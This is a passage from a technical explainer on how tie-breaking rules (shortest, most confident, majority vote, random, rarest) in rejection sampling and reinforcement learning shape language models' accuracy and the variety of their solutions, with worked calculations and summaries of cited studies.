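Chen and colleagues then tried the version with two solutions on harder tests. On AIME 2024, it used 46% fewer tokens and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. On GPQA, it used 35% fewer tokens and accuracy fell from 59.6% to 59.1%. They interpreted this as maintained performance. Each drop amounts to about one question, so the tests were too small to detect a moderate loss, but the results are good evidence against a collapse in accuracy on hard problems.

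### Choosing by length in every round

None of the training experiments above repeated the selection with a newly trained model. If the selection were repeated each round, the rule would pick the shortest outputs of a policy that already writes shorter ones, and the reductions would compound as calculated earlier. Even a constant 2% reduction per round would shorten outputs by 18% after ten rounds.

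With eight candidates, the rule picks the shortest solution that passes, even if most attempts at that length fail. The main criterion therefore limits the shortening only at a late stage.

Research on reinforcement learning suggests that there is a best output length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models on maths, and one of them also on code, with length penalties of different strengths. In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average output length and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. Qwen3-1.7B, however, did as well or slightly better without any penalty.

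They also found a reason for the decline at long lengths. As outputs grew longer, the most common answer to each problem was right more often, but individual answers varied more. A model that gives users one answer may therefore benefit from shorter outputs, while a system that takes a majority vote over many samples could do better with longer ones. Developers who choose training examples by length should evaluate the model the way they plan to use it.

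These results come from penalties in the reward, so we can't use them to determine the best length for a rejection sampling loop. Nohara and colleagues could also vary the strength of the penalty to find the peak, whereas the rule "take the shortest" has no strength to adjust.

One of their penalties grows with the share of attempts that succeed, so it is strongest on easy problems. A shortest-correct rule has a similar effect without being designed to, because easy prompts have more tied solutions to choose from. This is an advantage, since Chen and colleagues found the most redundant solutions on easy problems. But a model that learns to be brief on easy problems may also be brief on hard ones.

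### When length is a reasonable second criterion

Choosing the shortest solution is easy to justify if the developer wants a cheaper model, because every token takes time or costs money. The evidence doesn't support choosing it to improve accuracy, and the evidence for choosing the longest solution is weaker still. In Hassid and colleagues' experiment, choosing the longest solution made models slower without making them more accurate. A developer who wants checking steps can select for them directly.

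A developer who chooses by length should state the rule in the recipe and compare it with a random choice from the same tied sets. Lambert notes that many design choices in selecting completions are decided by such ablations. The comparison needs training sets of equal size, more than one training run, and separate results for easy and hard prompts. It also needs tests outside the training data's field, given the science scores of Guha and colleagues' two code models.

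The rule should also have a bound. There are several ways to set one:

- Apply it only to prompts where most candidates pass, such as six out of eight, and choose at random on the rest.
- Choose at random from the shorter part of the tied set. In the running example, the three shortest solutions have 95, 120 and 180 tokens, so the model would see block-counting a third of the time. Under the strict rule it would never see it.
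- Require a check, and take the shortest solution that contains one.
- Switch to random choice when average length reaches a target set in advance, or when accuracy on hard prompts starts to fall.

Length can also decide ties unintentionally, for instance when a script compares pairs of score and length, or when short outputs arrive first and are selected for that reason. The developer can check for this by comparing the average length of the selected outputs with the average length of outputs in the tied sets they came from. The two averages should be close if length plays no part.

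Comparing the chosen outputs with all candidates would make even a random tie-break look biased toward short outputs. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct responses averaged 7,817 tokens, while all its responses averaged about 12,500, calculated from its accuracy and the average lengths of correct and incorrect responses that Guha and colleagues report. The correctness check alone would therefore have made the training examples much shorter.

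## Choosing the output the model is most confident in

Unlike a solution's length, its probability under the policy changes during training. If a script breaks ties by keeping the most probable candidate, fine-tuning on that candidate makes it even more probable, so each round raises the probability that the next round uses to break ties. Some scripts apply a version of this rule without computing probabilities, for example by listing the greedy output first and keeping the first correct solution.

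### How the most common solution takes over

Suppose a policy always produces one of three correct solutions to a problem, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The developer draws four samples and keeps the most likely one. That is the 50% solution unless it is absent from all four samples, which happens with probability 0.5^4, or 6.25%. The developer keeps the 20% solution only if all four samples are that solution, which happens with probability 0.2^4, or 0.16%. The developer keeps the 30% solution the remaining 6.09% of the time.

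The table assumes that the policy imitates its training data perfectly. For comparison, it includes a rule that keeps the shortest solution, in a case where the rarest one is the shortest:

| Starting share | Likeliest kept, round 1 | Likeliest kept, round 2 | Shortest kept, round 1 | Shortest kept, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (longest) | 93.8% | over 99.9% | 6.3% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 6.1% | under 0.1% | 34.7% | 2.8% |
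| 20% (shortest) | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 59.0% | 97.2% |

Both rules pick by rank, so the arithmetic is the same as for any other trait. But a confidence rule always favours the solution that is already most likely, whereas a length rule can make a rare solution the usual one. The confidence rule therefore removes variety sooner, and the developer doesn't choose what the policy converges on.

The size of the lead hardly matters. If the model produces one solution 51% of the time and another 49% of the time, the first reaches 94% after one round. A lead that small could come from luck in the previous round's sampling. The developer can score every round's candidates with a frozen copy of the first policy, which prevents later sampling luck from changing the favourite, but the solution that led at the start still takes over.

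### Three measures of confidence that can disagree

Real solutions run to hundreds of tokens, so the probability of any exact text is tiny. Programs therefore work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Each term is zero or negative, so adding tokens can't raise the total. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives a per-token average. A third measure is the number of candidates that reach the same final answer, regardless of wording.

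Suppose a judge gives four solutions to the counting problem the same mark, and there is no answer key. The figures are invented:

| Method | Answer | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, forgets the overlap | 53 | 40 | −12 | −0.30 |
| Formula | 47 | 95 | −19 | −0.20 |
| Counts in blocks of fifteen | 47 | 180 | −27 | −0.15 |
| Writes out every number, misses one | 46 | 340 | −34 | −0.10 |

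Ranking by the total selects the 40-token solution. Ranking by the average selects the long list, because the next number in a list is easy to predict. Majority voting selects the answer 47 but leaves two solutions tied.

If an answer key first removes the wrong solutions, selecting by total keeps the formula solution, and selecting by average keeps the block-counting one. Majority voting can't break the tie between them, because all correct solutions to such a problem have the same answer. It helps only when the tied candidates have different answers, so it is mostly a substitute for an answer key.

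Choosing the solution with the highest total log-probability often means choosing the shortest one. If tokens average −0.2, adding ten more makes a solution about seven times less probable. Using the average log-probability per token can favor longer solutions, because predictable padding raises the average. For example, adding 100 nearly certain tokens, at −0.02 each, to a 100-token solution that averages −0.20 raises its average to −0.11. If a paper describes the chosen candidate only as the "most confident", readers can't tell which of these biases affected the selection.

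### What the theory of sharpening proves

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) studied the confidence rule as a way for a model to improve without outside feedback, a process they call *sharpening*. The version closest to rejection sampling chooses among the N responses to each prompt by total log-probability alone.

Their main assumption is that the model already gives its likeliest response a reasonable probability. They measure this with a *coverage coefficient*, the average over prompts of

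1 / (probability of the likeliest response)

The coefficient is 2 if the likeliest response has a probability of 50% on every prompt. If it has 50% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, the coefficient is 501, so a minority of prompts where this probability is low can dominate the average.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, fine-tuning produces a model that puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the most likely response for all but a fraction ε of prompts, where δ and ε are chosen tolerances. The guarantee holds if there are enough prompts and the number of samples per prompt is proportional to the coverage coefficient divided by ε, times a factor that grows slowly as δ shrinks. It also assumes that the model can represent the distribution of winning responses and that training finds the best fit. A second theorem shows that, in the worst case, any method that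 only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs more samples as the coverage coefficient grows.

The exact version of the theorem fits short answers better than full solutions. If the most likely text of a solution has a total log-probability of −19, its probability is about 1 in 180 million, so fifty samples will almost never include it. The rule then keeps the most likely text among the samples drawn. Huang and colleagues also prove versions for responses whose log-probability is close to the maximum, and these need much weaker coverage.

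The theorem is not about correctness. Complete sharpening makes the model always right on prompts where its most likely response is correct, and always wrong on the others. Suppose the most likely response is correct on 70 of 100 problems, and that before sharpening the model is right 60% of the time on those 70 and 40% of the time on the other 30. Sharpening then raises overall accuracy from 54% to 70%. If the most likely response were correct on only 40 problems, at the same rates, sharpening would lower accuracy from 48% to 40%.

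A model can also be right most of the time even though its most likely response is wrong. If one wrong solution has a probability of 40% and three correct ones have 20% each, accuracy is 60%. Sharpening towards the most likely response reduces accuracy to zero, while sharpening towards the majority answer raises it to 100%.

As with length, none of this is a reason to prefer one candidate over another once an answer key has removed those with wrong answers. A confidence tie-break might still favour sounder reasoning when the check is weak, but the theory doesn't establish that.

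Experiments by Huang and colleagues support the link between likelihood and correctness when no answer key is available. They sampled up to 50 responses per prompt from several models. Returning the most likely response was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, although it did not always beat greedy decoding. Choosing by average likelihood per token or by majority vote generally gave larger gains. In some cases, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. For GPT-3.5 on school maths problems, Huang and colleagues think this happened because the method selected short responses that left out the reasoning.

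They then trained two models on the likeliest of 50 responses, for one round and with three random seeds:

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy gain relative to greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8k (school maths) | 1.8% ± 0.6 |

These gains are probably somewhat high, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations on which selection had already worked well without training, and reported the best checkpoint of each run. They also used likelihood as the main criterion, so the results don't show how it performs as a tie-break among correct solutions.

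Another of their proofs suggests when to stop training. If a response has more than half of the probability, greedy decoding is certain to return it. If a developer serves greedy outputs, raising the leading solution in the earlier example from 93.8% to over 99.9% changes nothing for users, but it removes the remaining alternatives from later rounds of sampling.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

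Training on human ratings can favor the outputs a model is most confident in, even if no code selects for confidence. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025, accepted at ICML 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and that models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

Their model of the reward for response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

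Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the base model, before any training on ratings. The weight α measures how strongly raters favour typical text, and ε is noise that affects all responses to a prompt equally. Developers usually train a model to maximise such a reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best policy under that objective is proportional to

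π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the exponent γ greater than one, which widens the gaps between likely and unlikely responses. If several responses are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative shares. With γ = 2, the shares of the three solutions change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 66%, 24% and 11%.

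A difference in quality can easily outweigh a small bias. If α is 0.05, the 50% solution, being 2.5 times as likely as the 20% solution, gets a bonus that is larger by 0.05 × ln 2.5, or about 0.046. Training raises the rarer solution's share relative to the common one if the rarer solution is better by more than that. When the two are equally good, the common one gains however small α is. This is why Zhang and colleagues call the bias a tie-breaker.

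To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Increasing the difference in typicality from one standard deviation below its average to one above raised a response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

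Results were similar in four other preference datasets. In samples of 2,500 pairs from each, the preferred response was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But GPT-4 gave the ratings in one of these datasets, and the pairs were not matched on correctness.

The bias seems real, though α may partly reflect differences in quality. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more typical.

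A larger problem with using the estimate to predict collapse is that Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the per-token average, while the exponent applies to the probability of the whole response. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.57, the formula gives γ = 6.7, which would move the 50% solution to 97%. If raters instead respond to the average, the bonus for a 200-token response is 200 times smaller, and the exponent is only 1.03. The data therefore support the direction of the effect but not its size. Zhang and colleagues also measured raters, not a model trained on their ratings, so they derived the step from the bias to mode collapse rather than observing it.

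The formula also shows how a soft preference for confidence differs from one for a fixed trait. Suppose α/β is 0.5, and each round's penalty is for moving away from the latest policy. If the bonus always uses the base model's probabilities, the exponent grows by 0.5 per round. If it uses the latest policy's probabilities, the exponent grows by a factor of 1.5. For the solution that starts at 50%, the shares are:

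| After round | Bonus from the base model | Bonus from the latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 3 | 72% | 82% |
| 5 | 83% | 98% |
| 10 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Human raters are closer to the case in the middle column because their sense of what is familiar doesn't change with each round, while a model that scores its own outputs is closer to the case in the last column.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt so that the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. In one comparison, five ordinary requests for a joke about cars all returned the same joke, while the new prompt returned five different ones. Across creative-writing tasks, the new prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Much of the variety was therefore still available in the trained models. The prompt could supply more varied candidates to a selection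 script, but the script would still be biased toward likely ones.

### Training on the majority answer

Majority voting gives the clearest evidence of how repeatedly selecting for agreement affects a policy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning without an answer key. At each step, the model generated 32 solutions to each of 16 maths problems. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer to that problem, and 0 otherwise.

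At first this worked about as well as training with an answer key. On two of three training sets, the best test accuracy essentially matched that of a model trained with the key. On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition problems, the model reached 75% of the final performance of training with the key. Peak accuracy on all three was about twice that of the original model.

Accuracy on the DAPO run peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement among the samples jumped to nearly its maximum. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This policy is optimal under the reward because 32 identical answers always agree. A run on the easier MATH training set also collapsed when it continued beyond two passes through the data.

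Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. A small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO, was enough to identify a good stopping point. Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse over three passes. They also took the majority answers once from the original model and kept them fixed, which stabilised training and gave similar accuracy. This last result suggests that updating the labels as the policy changes causes the collapse, since errors in fixed labels can't grow from step to step.

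Training on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not lead to the collapse. The model settled on one answer for nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. Once all samples for a problem agree, they all receive the same reward, so further training changes the model little.

### Why random tie-breaking does not prevent the collapse

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) explains why the number of problems matters. Ding cites results from He et al., who found that majority-vote training was stable with up to 128 problems but failed consistently with 512 or more.

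In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The policy's preference on a problem is the sum of a part that belongs to that problem and a part that all problems share, such as a general tendency to answer +. Voting strengthens both. With N problems, each separate part receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared part receives all of it. More problems therefore leave each one undecided for longer, and a small shared bias has more time to grow. It grows while problems are undecided, which for votes among three samples means that + has a probability between 21% and 79%. The critical number of problems is approximately

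ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance and λ is the strength of the shared part. G measures how undecided the problems are at the start, and is smaller for a more confident model.

Simulations agreed closely, with the change coming at about 536 problems when λ was 0.1 and each problem's preferred answer started at 62%. In runs that collapsed, agreement rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number of problems from 5,750 to 60.

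Ding breaks tied votes at random, and the policy still collapses. Ties never occur in the main simulations, because three votes between two answers always produce a majority. Votes among eight or sixteen samples can tie. If each sample has a 62% chance of giving one of the two answers, about a fifth of eight-sample votes and an eighth of sixteen-sample votes would. These runs also collapsed, but the critical number of problems rose from 548 with three samples to 876 with eight and 1,557 with sixteen. Random tie-breaking doesn't explain the rise, since runs with five samples, where ties are impossible, also needed more problems (793).

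A coin toss settles a 4–4 vote without favouring either answer. The pressure comes from votes such as 5–3 and 6–2, which the current favourite wins more often. With three samples, an answer at 62% wins 68% of the votes, and training then rewards every sample that agrees with it. Random choice removes the bias of a tie-break, but here the main criterion itself favours whatever is already common. (Variety can also shrink among equally rewarded outputs without any confidence rule, as the next section explains.)

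Ding also tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network had to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum, and the 924 runs used different versions of it. One version could not learn a shared preference for + or −, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding restored a strong shared preference, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared preference causes this kind of collapse.

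Predicting collapse was harder. Ding first trained each network briefly on correct answers, then measured its shared and separate parts before the label-free training. Predictions based on these measurements were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network that should not have collapsed did so in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

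A reward for keeping + and − answers balanced across problems stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network learned a rule that produced balanced answers but was unrelated to the task. A developer who monitors only the mix of final answers could miss this failure.

The same coupling might affect solution methods. A policy could prefer the formula on some counting problems and block-counting on others, and a confidence tie-break applied to each problem separately would preserve that mix. But the policy uses the same weights for every problem, so a slight overall preference for the formula could spread to all of them. This remains a hypothesis because Ding's experiments tracked only final answers. To test it, a developer would have to record the method used on each problem as the number of training problems grows.

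## Choosing at random, keeping every tied output, or favouring rare ones

A random choice among tied outputs favours no trait, so it avoids the selection pressure that builds up under a length or confidence rule. If 10% of the tied outputs count in blocks, about 10% of the training examples will too. Block-counting can still disappear after enough rounds, because each training set is a finite sample and a round that happens to contain few block-counting solutions leaves fewer for the next. Training can also favour the more common of two equally good solutions, even when selection is random.

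### How chance alone reduces variety

Let q be the share of tied outputs that have some trait, and suppose a round keeps N outputs, drawn independently at random from the tied ones. The share among the kept outputs, q′, equals q on average and has variance q(1 − q)/N. If the model imitates its training data perfectly, the new policy produces outputs with the trait with probability q′.

A simple measure of variety is q(1 − q). It is highest when half of the outputs have the trait, and zero when all of them do or none do. The average of q′² is q² plus the variance, so the average of q′(1 − q′) is:

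q − q² − q(1 − q)/N = q(1 − q)(1 − 1/N)

Each round therefore removes a fraction 1/N of the variety on average:

| Outputs kept per round (N) | Variety left after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This is the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, in which the population always has N copies of a gene and each copy in the next generation comes from a randomly chosen copy in the last. Geneticists call the resulting loss of variety *drift*. A trait's expected share never changes, so its chance of eventually taking over completely equals its starting share. Block-counting would have a 10% chance of becoming the only method and a 90% chance of vanishing.

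The model assumes that the trait doesn't affect correctness, that N stays constant, and that a lost trait never comes back. Real policies give almost every text some small probability, so a lost trait could reappear.

N is less obvious for a language model. Suppose a recipe keeps one random solution for each of 10,000 prompts. If the policy has a single general tendency to count in blocks, all 10,000 examples inform it and drift is negligible. If the policy memorises each prompt separately, N is 1, and after one round it gives the same solution every time it sees a given prompt. About 10% of the prompts would still get a block-counting solution, so a developer who checked only the overall mix would see no change. Real models fall between these extremes.

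Drift is slower when the model learns only partially from the outputs it keeps. With a transfer rate of h, it picks up only a fraction h of each chance deviation, so the share of variety lost per round falls from 1/N to h²/N, where N is the number of outputs kept per round. If N is ten and h is one half, 78% of the variety remains after ten rounds, compared with 35% under full learning.

Keeping old data also helps preserve variety. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of expert iteration that adds each round's examples to all the earlier ones. With ten new examples per round and perfect imitation, 85% of the variety would remain after ten rounds, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total.

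### Equal rewards and a single survivor

Reinforcement learning can concentrate a policy on one solution even if all correct solutions earn the same reward. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyse this in a very small model. The policy chooses among K good actions, which earn a reward of 1, and one bad action, which earns 0. Each action stands for a whole strategy for solving a problem. The policy stores one number per action, its *logit*, and an action's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit.

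They consider GRPO, which the third section described, and REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods of this kind. REINFORCE samples one action at a time. If the action earns a reward, the algorithm raises that action's logit by η(1 − p), where p is the action's probability and η is the step size, and lowers every other action's logit by η times that action's own probability.

According to their theorem, if training has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy and the step size is small enough, both algorithms end with all the probability on one good action.

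The proof begins by showing that the bad action dies out, since its logit only ever falls. It then shows that success feeds on itself. Under REINFORCE, the average change in a good action's logit is

η × (probability of the action) × (probability of the bad action)

A good action with a probability of 50% therefore gains 2.5 times as much as one with a probability of 20%. If the good actions start out equally likely, chance in the early samples makes one of them more likely than the others.

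The last part of the proof has a gap for REINFORCE. It requires the expected odds against the leading action to fall at every step, but they can rise once the bad action has become very unlikely. With two good actions at 60% and 40%, no bad action and a step size of 0.1, the expected odds against the leader rise by about 0.5% per step. The theorem is still a reasonable guide to what a developer would see. The mix of actions changes quickly while it is even and very slowly once one action dominates, so the policy spends more and more of its time close to a single action. But it might occasionally switch to another, which the theorem rules out.

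With the penalty, however, Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE settles on a final policy, the good actions keep the proportions they had at the start. When the policy stops changing, the effects of the reward and the penalty on each logit must cancel. Good actions all earn the same reward, so the penalty must affect them equally, which requires training to have multiplied their probabilities by the same factor. Two good actions that start at 50% and 20% end in the ratio 2.5 to 1. The penalty can't restore variety that the starting policy lacked, so a starting ratio of 98 to 2 would also persist. The proof covers only REINFORCE.

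### Why training can favour the commoner solution

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* compares STaR, one of the expert-iteration recipes named in the first section, with GRPO. In this analysis, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, take two correct solutions with probabilities a and b, and write ρ for the total probability of all correct solutions. Under STaR, the logarithm of a/b grows at the rate

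(a − b) / ρ

so any lead keeps growing. Under GRPO, the rate is zero. The ratio stays the same on average, but nothing restores it after a chance deviation, and the policy drifts until a few solutions dominate. The noise in their equations has the Wright–Fisher form, with the batch size in place of N.

The result for STaR seems to contradict the neutral calculation above, since STaR also trains on correct outputs without preferring any of them. The two differ in how far each round of training goes.

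Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities of 50% and 20%, and wrong ones make up the other 30%. With many samples, the correct ones split 71% to 29%, which is the same ratio of 2.5. A model that fits this data exactly ends with that ratio. But gradient descent gets there in steps, and each step changes a logit in proportion to the solution's share of the data minus its current probability. With a step size of 1, the first step adds 0.21 to the commoner solution's logit and 0.09 to the rarer one's, so the ratio rises:

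| Training steps | Ratio, same data throughout | Ratio, new samples at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 3.41 |
| Many | 2.50 | keeps rising |

On a fixed training set, the ratio overshoots and then returns to 2.5. If the developer draws new samples after each step, the new data reflects the overshoot and the ratio never returns to 2.5. A recipe that trains briefly and samples often can therefore favour common solutions even if its tie-breaking rule does not. Training each round to convergence avoids this, and the recipe then favours neither common nor rare solutions, apart from drift.

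The effect in the table also depends on some solutions being wrong. When every sample is correct, the data has the same mix as the policy and the average step is zero. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's formula still predicts growth at the rate a − b in that case, so it probably overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning in late rounds, when most outputs are correct.

Their result for GRPO is also in dispute. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find that GRPO ends with whichever good solution was most common at the start. The two analyses use different update rules. The first multiplies the probabilities of equally scored solutions by the same factor. Rad and colleagues apply the ordinary gradient to the logits, which gives the more probable solution a larger update, as in the theorem of Dang and colleagues. Neither rule describes a language model exactly, because the model's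 outputs share one set of weights instead of each having its own logit.

Repeated runs from the same starting policy could help distinguish these explanations. If drift determines which solution survives, the runs should end with different solutions, roughly in proportion to their starting shares. If training favours the more common solution, most runs should end with the solution that was most common at the start.

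### What happened to variety in training runs

In an early measurement, Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration increased the variety of solutions at first. They trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on school maths problems. They sampled up to 96 solutions per problem, removed wrong answers and duplicates, trained on everything left and restarted each round from the original model. They measured variety both by comparing the full text of solutions and by comparing only the sequence of calculations.

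Both measures rose over the first two rounds. After that, the variety of calculations levelled off or fell slightly, while the larger model's wording kept getting more varied. After four rounds, nearly every solution from that model had a unique text, but the variety of its calculations had peaked after round two. A developer who counted distinct texts would have concluded that variety was still growing.

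These models started at about 5% accuracy, and variety rose most while accuracy was rising fastest. The result is therefore weak evidence about a policy that already solves most of its prompts. The study also didn't include a comparison with a recipe that kept one solution per problem.

The number of passes through the data also affects how varied the solutions are. In the same paper, the smaller model produced an average of 3.7 different correct solutions in 96 attempts after two passes through a fixed training set, but only 2.9 after four. Dang and colleagues saw a stronger effect when they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for ten passes and sampled 100 solutions per problem. The model increasingly repeated one line of reasoning for each problem. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint restored almost all the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. They tested averaging after ordinary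 fine-tuning and as a starting point for reinforcement learning, so its effect between rounds of expert iteration is unknown.

The most direct measurements of variety among correct outputs come from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with several valid solutions, such as colouring a graph or planning a meal from limited ingredients. A program checks each output and identifies which solution it gives, so a change of wording doesn't count as a new solution. They measure the probability that two correct outputs to the same prompt are different solutions. When there are only two possible solutions, this probability is 2q(1 − q), twice the quantity in the drift calculation.

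They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods in each of five domains, using five random seeds. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest loss was in Python programming, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after.

Every correct output in these runs received the same reward, so the loss of variety can't be explained by scoring that favoured one correct solution over another. These runs don't show whether the cause was drift or a bias towards common solutions, and they didn't use rejection sampling. But they are good evidence that treating ties equally is not enough to preserve variety under these algorithms.

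Variety is also low in much stronger models. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 128 graph-colouring problems eight times and got every answer right, but it gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. The study can't show which stage of the model's training caused this.

A loss of variety on some prompts can spread to others. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tracked two models during GRPO training on maths problems. The reward provides no direct signal on a problem until the model has found a correct answer. Yet on problems that were still unsolved, the models in training produced fewer different answers than the original models did with the same number of samples. They also solved fewer training problems by the end than repeated sampling from the original models would have. This suggests that in expert iteration,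 lost variety on easy prompts could reduce the number of hard prompts that ever enter the training set.

### What to keep from a tied set

The options differ in how they weight both solutions and prompts. The table applies five of them to the running example, where three of the five correct solutions use the formula, one counts in blocks and one writes out every number. The last column applies them to the exam questions in *Aryabhata*, and gives the share of training that would come from questions the model solved only once in four attempts:

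| What the recipe keeps | Formula / blocks / full list | Training weight on questions solved once |
|---|---|---|
| One output at random | 60 / 20 / 20 on average | 10% |
| All tied outputs | 60 / 20 / 20 | 3% |
| All tied outputs, with equal weight per prompt | 60 / 20 / 20 | 10% |
| One output per method | 33 / 33 / 33 | 3% to 10% |
| One output from the rarest method | 0 / 50 / 50 on average | 10% |

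**Choosing one output at random** preserves each prompt's mix of tied outputs on average and takes the least compute to train on. However, it would discard about 71% of the correct solutions in *Aryabhata* and is the option most prone to drift. The risk is greatest over several training passes, because the model sees the same solution to a prompt each time. Drawing a new tied output on each pass avoids this repetition without adding training compute.

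**Keeping all tied outputs** reduces drift because each prompt contributes more examples. It also gives easy prompts more weight (see the first section), which can change the mix of methods even though the rule is neutral within each prompt. Suppose the policy uses the formula on half of its prompts and always passes, and counts in blocks on the other half and passes a quarter of the time. With eight samples per prompt, block-counting makes up 20% of the training data if the developer keeps every passing output, and 47% if the developer keeps one per solved prompt.

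**Equal weight per prompt** fixes this by dividing each solution's weight by the number of tied solutions to its prompt. On average, it gives the same training signal as choosing one at random, but with less noise. The main drawback is the extra computation, since *Aryabhata* would have about 3.4 times as many examples to process. It also gives more influence to lucky guesses. If a four-option multiple-choice question is far too hard for the model, two of eight guesses will be right on average, and those two together get as much weight as eight sound solutions to another question.

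**Removing duplicates** by comparing exact text would have had almost no effect on the larger Llama-2 model's later outputs, even though many of them repeated the same calculations. A filter that recognises methods moves the mix towards equal shares, so it is no longer neutral. With two methods, four tied outputs per prompt, equal weight per prompt and a model that perfectly imitates its training data, a method that starts at 10% of outputs rises to 17%, 27% and 36% over three rounds. This protects rare methods, but it also promotes a poor method that passes the test, and it works only if the developer can tell methods apart.

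The replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues extends this idea by storing each distinct correct solution to a training prompt the first time the model finds it. The program then periodically trains the model on the stored solutions, giving each one equal weight however often the model found it. A solution stays in the training data even if it doesn't appear in new samples. This matters for rare solutions, because one with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of batches of 16 samples.

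Replay improved average accuracy and variety in all three models they trained. On the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the main version raised pass@8 by 90% compared with a standard variant of GRPO. Another version, which replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, was about as accurate across the five domains but preserved less variety. This suggests that the gain in accuracy comes mainly from replaying past successes, and the additional variety from weighting them equally.

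The variety was useful when the problems changed. The researchers took eight answers from each model and then removed an option from the problem, such as a colour or an ingredient. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer among their eight that still worked.

A penalty for moving away from the original policy did worse than replay on average, because it had to give up some accuracy to preserve the same variety. It did better than replay in two domains where the original policy was already varied. Replay can only keep solutions that the model finds at least once, and these experiments used problems where a program can identify each solution.

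**Choosing the rarest method first** is a deterministic rule that can increase variety, at least for a while, but it doesn't stop when the shares are equal. Suppose the script ranks two methods by their share in the latest policy's outputs and keeps the rarer one whenever it appears among four tied outputs. If each new policy imitates the kept outputs perfectly, a method that starts at 10% goes to 34%, 81%, 44%, 90% and 66% in successive rounds. The corrections often overshoot, so the policy swings back and forth instead of settling at equal shares.

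Rare solutions are also more likely to have passed the test by luck. Suppose 90% of a policy's solutions are sound, and the test passes 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. With random choice, about 2% of the training examples are flawed. But flawed solutions that pass may well look unlike the others. If they always count as the rarest, and the developer draws eight candidates, about 15% of the training examples are flawed. Favouring rare solutions would then make the policy worse than it was before training, when 10% of its solutions were flawed, even though the test is fairly accurate. In the GRPO model of Rad and colleagues, by contrast, flawed solutions die out whenever the test passes a larger share of sound solutions than of flawed ones.

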